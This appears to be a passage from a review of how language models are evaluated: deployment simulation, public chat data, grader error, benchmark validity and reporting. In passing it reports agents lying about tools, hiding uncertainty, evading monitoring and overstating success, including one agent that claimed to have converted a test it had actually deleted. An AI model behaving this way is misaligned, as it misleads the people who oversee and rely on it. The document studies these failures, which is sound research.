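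This is strong evidence that the extra information makes simulated runs more realistic, but weaker evidence that they are realistic enough. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The team also tuned the simulator over several rounds to get its output past this judge, while strengthening the judge in the same rounds. A stronger model, or an engineer who knew the code, might still have told the endings apart.

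For forecasting, it matters more that a simulation reproduces real rates of misbehaviour than that a judge can't spot it. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own internal tasks with the simulator, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The published comparison with real rates covers only GPT-5.4, so it tests the environment but not a forecast for a new model.

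### A public substitute for private conversations

Because only the developer has recent ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their anonymised chats.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but it isn't reliable enough to show which of two closely matched models is better.

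*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added OpenAI's o3 to the comparison and examined where WildChat fails. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was less than a factor of about 11. The forecasts reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though no model in WildChat had behaved that way. But six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, had raw errors about 37 times as large as the rest. This figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times reported for all the misalignment categories, unless the two averages were calculated differently. Larger errors in the agent-related categories make sense, because WildChat contains little work with tools. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

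Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misalignment. Hiding it increased Sheahan and Carroll's average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is expected because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations meant to draw out serious misbehaviour. The rankings of these eleven models on the two tests were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

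The evidence does not yet show that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. Both scores also followed a similar trend over time, so the models' ages may explain part of the agreement.

An OpenAI grader may also favour replies from other OpenAI models, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". Replacing the grader with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another laboratory would have been a better check.

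### Missing traffic and grader errors

The private conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, chats from business accounts and OpenAI employees, and any use of the models through other companies' software. Codex appeared only in the separate experiment on tools. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before the analysis and published only totals.

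These rules protect users, but they also remove some of the traffic where misbehaviour might be most serious. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and a company that builds its own product supplies its own system prompt. The check after release used the same filters, so good agreement between forecast and real rates does not show that the forecast was accurate for the excluded traffic.

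Grader errors are similarly hard to see. If a grader catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless replies, the measured rate is

$$\hat p=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the true rate is 3 per 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate would be almost 13 per 100,000, more than four times the true one. The graders would make the same mistakes on simulated and real conversations, so the forecast could match the later measurement even if both were wrong. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect. The graders also depend on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

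### Outside checks and continued use

OpenAI designed the method, supplied the conversations, ran its own models and graded the results. Registering the forecasts limited its freedom to choose a flattering analysis, but nobody outside the company can rerun the main experiment. No other group appears to have published a replication. The WildChat version would be easiest to repeat, but checking its forecasts still requires a developer's private rates.

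Outside researchers have measured misbehaviour in real use without simulating a new model. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent reported converting a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

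By comparison, OpenAI's grader found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in 0.26% of ChatGPT replies. The two figures don't conflict, because a coding session can contain many replies, the agents and tasks were different, and Zhang counted only severe cases. Zhang's study shows that outsiders can measure real rates if they have the transcripts, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's forecasts are accurate.

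Independent checks may become easier. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Assessors with access to real traffic could test the graders and compare forecasts with outcomes.

OpenAI uses simulation alongside its older tests. It says the method has already revealed blind spots in those tests and informed release decisions. Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, still includes a section on challenging prompts. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between how agents behave in safety evaluations and how they behave in real use.

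## Choosing test conditions for a given claim

Deployment simulation requires access to private conversations and a working copy of the product, whereas a tester can ask almost any model a question without context. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to claim.

### The case for short isolated tests

Isolated tests are cheap because a benchmark with an answer key needs no human raters once it exists. A developer can therefore run it after every stage of training. By contrast, for *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) paid 2,104 people to compare replies from just four models with GPT-3.5's.

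Isolated tests are also easy for anyone with the questions and the model to repeat, and a tester can change one phrase while leaving everything else alone. Dubiński and colleagues could attribute misaligned answers to a mention of fish because the rest of each question stayed much the same. Two real conversations usually differ in too many ways for such a comparison.

Short prompts are often the only practical way to test a base model. They also let testers deliberately look for dangers too rare to turn up in a simulation. If a failure follows a particular kind of request, a tester can make that request a hundred times, though the result won't show how often users make it.

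### How well benchmarks predict preference, success and use

Schaeffer and colleagues compared the scores of four Llama 2 chat models on 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most kinds of rating. But benchmark scores were largely unrelated to ratings of language assistance and open question answering, and ratings for safety and adversarial prompts tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

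However, the study compared only four models, which differed mainly in size. A correlation across four models must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study is good evidence that larger models in one family do better on both measures, but weak evidence that benchmarks are useful for choosing between similar models.

A predictor can look better than it is when it is tested on a wide range of models. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) measured how consistently models judged contests between other models. Across all the models, this score correlated at 0.91 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous replies. Within the weak, middle and strong groups, the correlations were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12. The score separated strong models from weak ones but barely predicted which strong model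 people preferred.

Two other papers report Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ordered the same way in two rankings minus the share ordered oppositely. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found an average tau of 0.48 between rankings from language-model judges and Chatbot Arena's, or agreement on about 74% of pairs. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared a multi-turn ranking of five models with rankings from Chatbot Arena (tau 0.60), GPQA-Diamond (0.40), the academic test Humanity's Last Exam (0.20) and BrowseComp (0.00). Five models form only ten pairs, so these figures are only descriptive.

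Human votes partly reflect presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. After adjustment for the model and other features of the reply, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and a reply with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds. Adjusting the ranking for formatting, length and language moved 36 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking did not clearly agree better with capability benchmarks, and features such as length can reflect a more complete answer. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

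Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to whether a model completed its task. *GAUGE* (2026) evaluated 25 task-oriented agents with simulated users and found that none of five subjective ratings had a correlation with task success above 0.17 in either direction. Conversations that raters found satisfactory failed 57.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the whole sample. A benchmark could therefore predict preference perfectly and still fail to predict task success.

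Common-sense benchmarks predict success on some tasks better than others. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four common-sense benchmarks, revised versions of all four, and eight other tasks that should require common sense. They checked whether the benchmarks improved predictions based on model size and general ability. The benchmarks helped most with tasks about false beliefs and physical events, but predicted performance on sarcasm and emotional inference poorly. The revised versions were no better. Every task used probability scoring, and some had fewer than 100 items, so the results are weak evidence about conversations with users.

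*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collected published correlations between agent rankings. In one comparison of public and hidden results, the correlation was −0.13 on an execution track and 0.69 on a planning track. The execution figure came from a sample of 13 and has a confidence interval of −0.64 to 0.45, so it is consistent with anything from strong disagreement to moderate agreement.

Predicting how much people will use a model is a different problem again, because customers also care about price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matched an index of eight benchmarks with traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. In late 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but the average score of the models people used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Choosing a cheaper model for translation is sensible if it translates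 well enough. An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), detected no relation between the index and traffic across 26 models (correlation −0.13). It covered only models that were already popular, which narrows the range and makes a relation harder to detect.

### Why a correct ranking can come with the wrong rate

A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Suppose that model $m$ scores $T_m$ on a test and $U_m$ in use, and that

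$$U_m=a+bT_m+e_m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model and $e_m$ is specific to model $m$. If $a=0$, $b=0.5$ and every $e_m$ is zero, models with test scores of 90%, 80% and 60% will score 45%, 40% and 30% in use. The test ranks them perfectly and doubles every rate.

The ranking fails when the model-specific terms are large enough. If $b$ is positive and model 1 leads on the test, model 2 will do better in use when

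$$e_2-e_1>b(T_1-T_2).$$

A small test lead is therefore easy to overturn.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR compared models' automated scores on SWE-bench Verified with approval rates from human reviewers. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores.

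METR doesn't argue against using the benchmark to compare models. But it found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, a difference that automated tests don't score. This would mean a lower $e_m$ for GPT-5 in the equation. In the study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o still outperformed Llama when people used the models, but by a smaller margin.

Better scoring can change both success rates and rankings. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

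### Conditions for five kinds of claim

| Claim | What must match deployment | What may differ | Suitable comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning preserved knowledge | The subject and language of the questions | Prompt format, solved examples and scoring rule, if each model can handle them | The model immediately before fine-tuning, including a base model |
| Best achievable ability | The tools, time and number of attempts that the claim assumes | Wording, examples and system prompt | An earlier model, with equal effort spent on finding good prompts |
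| Typical assistant behaviour | Chat template, sampling settings, free replies, and a range of ordinary requests and histories | The exact system prompt of any one product | An earlier chat-tuned model under the same prompts |
| Frequency of a harm in one product | Traffic, system prompt, histories, tools, sampling settings and definition of harm | The mix of sampled conversations, if the tester reweights the results | The model now in the product |
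| Worst-case behaviour | Safeguards, tools and the access an attacker would have | How common or natural the prompts are | An earlier model attacked with equal effort, or the same model without safeguards |

A bare test can be enough for the first claim and sometimes for the second. For the second, a low score may reflect a poor prompt, so the tester should try several prompts. A base model is a poor comparison for typical behaviour because the prompt largely determines which character the model plays.

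In a test of worst-case behaviour, one harmful reply proves that the failure is possible, but even a thousand safe replies cannot rule it out, because an untested attack might still work.

### Varying one condition at a time

A tester who doesn't know which conditions matter can run a factorial test, which tries combinations of conditions on the models before and after fine-tuning. Suppose there are four conditions with two settings each:

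- system prompt: none or the production prompt
- history: none or the earlier conversation
- answer format: a single letter or a free reply
- tools: off or on

Every combination would require $2^4=16$ runs per model. A cheaper design starts with the bare test and changes one condition at a time, which takes five runs per model. Let $S_0$ be the score before fine-tuning and $S_1$ the score after it. The interaction between fine-tuning and condition $k$ is

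$$\gamma_k=[S_1(k)-S_1(\text{bare})]-[S_0(k)-S_0(\text{bare})].$$

This is the same difference-in-differences calculation that showed how much solved examples helped base and chat-tuned models.

If the production prompt raises both models' scores by 10 points, $\gamma_k$ is zero, and the bare test gives the right gap between the models but the wrong score for each. If $\gamma_k$ is not zero, the measured benefit of fine-tuning depends on whether the test includes the production prompt. The ranking reverses when $\gamma_k$ has the opposite sign to the bare-test gap and is larger in magnitude.

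Changing one condition at a time can't show how conditions interact. For instance, tools might help only when the system prompt explains them. Adding one run with all the production settings helps check for interactions. If the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect, the tester needs to run more combinations. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple gap between two models takes about twice as many replies per run, assuming independent replies and similar variances.

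In the scaffold experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the effect of one system prompt depended heavily on the model. The prompt told models to propose a plan and wait for the user's approval. On a 0-to-2 scale for letting the user steer the work, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.00 to 1.50 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.42. The interaction, which is the difference between these two changes, is $1.50-0.09=1.41$ points. That is very large for this scale, even with only 12 questions per average. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested each model's change for significance separately, but a significant change in one model and a non-significant change in another don't by themselves show that the models differ. A direct test of the interaction would compare the two changes with each other.

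### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A software company fine-tunes its support assistant on answers from its help pages and wants to know whether to replace the old version with the new one. Testers write out 1,000 customer problems as complete questions. They then add the production system prompt, and finally replace the questions with the real conversation prefixes they came from. A grader marks whether each reply is correct and useful.

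| Set-up | Predecessor | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model's lead | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare questions | 78% | 84% | +6 | – |
| With the production system prompt | 80% | 81% | +1 | −5 |
| With the prompt and real prefixes | 74% | 66% | −8 | −9 |

The changes add up to the final result:

$$6-5-9=-8.$$

The fine-tuned model is more accurate about the help pages. But it often answers without checking which version of the software a customer has, even though the system prompt requires this check. In longer conversations, it also repeats advice that the customer has already tried.

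If each score comes from 1,000 independent replies, the 95% confidence interval is about +3 to +9 points for the bare lead and about −12 to −4 points for the final lead. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The system prompt's contribution is less certain, with an interval from about −10 points to just below zero.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the testers also run the real prefixes without the system prompt, and the predecessor scores 73% and the fine-tuned model 72%. Adding the prefixes first changes the lead from +6 to −1, a contribution of −7, and then adding the system prompt contributes another −7. Averaging over the two orders gives −6 for the system prompt and −8 for the prefixes.

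The prefixes change the customer's wording as well as the history. To separate the two effects, the testers could place the written-out question at the end of each real conversation. The company can already conclude that it should not make the switch with the present prompt, but the fine-tuned model might not lose with a prompt written for it.

### What a report should state

Readers need enough detail to repeat a test and to see which claims it supports:

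- **Prompt strings:** the complete text the model received, including template markers, default system messages, solved examples and any words that began the reply.
- **Sampling settings:** the model version, temperature, length limit, reasoning mode and number of replies per prompt.
- **Scoring rule:** the extraction code or the grader's model and prompt, the treatment of unreadable answers, and the rule's agreement with human judgements.
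- **Uncertainty:** the number of prompts and replies, with confidence intervals for the differences between models as well as for each score. Several replies to one prompt don't count as independent prompts.
- **Level of the claim:** whether the conclusion concerns the model, its replies, its interactions or a deployed product.

Bean and colleagues also advise testers to measure how much a required format affects the score and to check automatic answer extraction for errors and bias. Letting a model retry after a formatting mistake helps separate its ability to follow the format from its ability to do the task.

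For the level of the claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues provide a six-row template. It distinguishes four levels: what training put into the model, the quality of replies to fixed inputs, behaviour over an interaction, and the behaviour of a whole system in its workplace. For the invented support assistant, a completed version might look like this:

| Field in the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim level | Response: single replies to fixed inputs |
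| Model-level evidence | Supervised fine-tuning on help pages; 84% on bare questions, against 78% for the predecessor |
| Interactional evidence | Clarifying requests, correcting misunderstandings and helping users check answers: not measured |
| Scaffolding held fixed or varied | System prompt and history varied; tools off |
| Deployment context | One company's customers, with human staff available on request |
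| Scope of claim | Fewer good replies than the predecessor with this prompt and these conversations |

"Not measured" is a valid answer in the template. A company can still leave most rows empty, but readers can then see when a claim about a product rests only on tests of replies. The template doesn't explicitly cover sampling settings, the scoring rule or confidence intervals, so it should be used alongside the list above, not instead of it.

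Vishwarupe and colleagues add a rule that evidence at one level is enough for a claim at that level, but gives only an upper bound for higher levels. The first part is reasonable if the test is sound, but the second is too strong, because a system can do better than its model does alone. In their experiment, adding a system prompt made Claude much better at helping users check answers. Evidence from a lower level is better described as incomplete, because it can overstate or understate performance at higher levels.

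### The cost to comparability

Matching a test to one product makes it harder to compare models from different companies. If one company reports harm in 2% of replies and another in 3%, the difference could come from their customers, system prompts or graders. Outsiders usually can't rerun either test because the conversations are private. Even a comparison within one product may be unfair, because engineers have often adjusted the system prompt to suit the model already in use.

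The fixed set of scaffolds that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would make scores comparable again, but the scores would still depend on which scaffolds are chosen. A set made up mostly of prompts that ask for help with checking answers would favour Claude over GPT-4o, given how differently the two models responded to such prompts. Testers should therefore publish the score under each scaffold as well as any average.

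Vishwarupe and colleagues argue against relying instead on the usage data that companies already collect. They say clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system meets the company's goals, not whether users can check what it tells them. Users in OpenAI's trials seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which supports this argument.

The objection is strongest for public rankings, where readers want to compare many models and have no single product in mind. It is much weaker when a company is deciding whether to release a model in its own product. In the support example, a shared benchmark of bare questions would have made the fine-tuned model easy to compare with its rivals, but it would have led the company to choose the wrong assistant.
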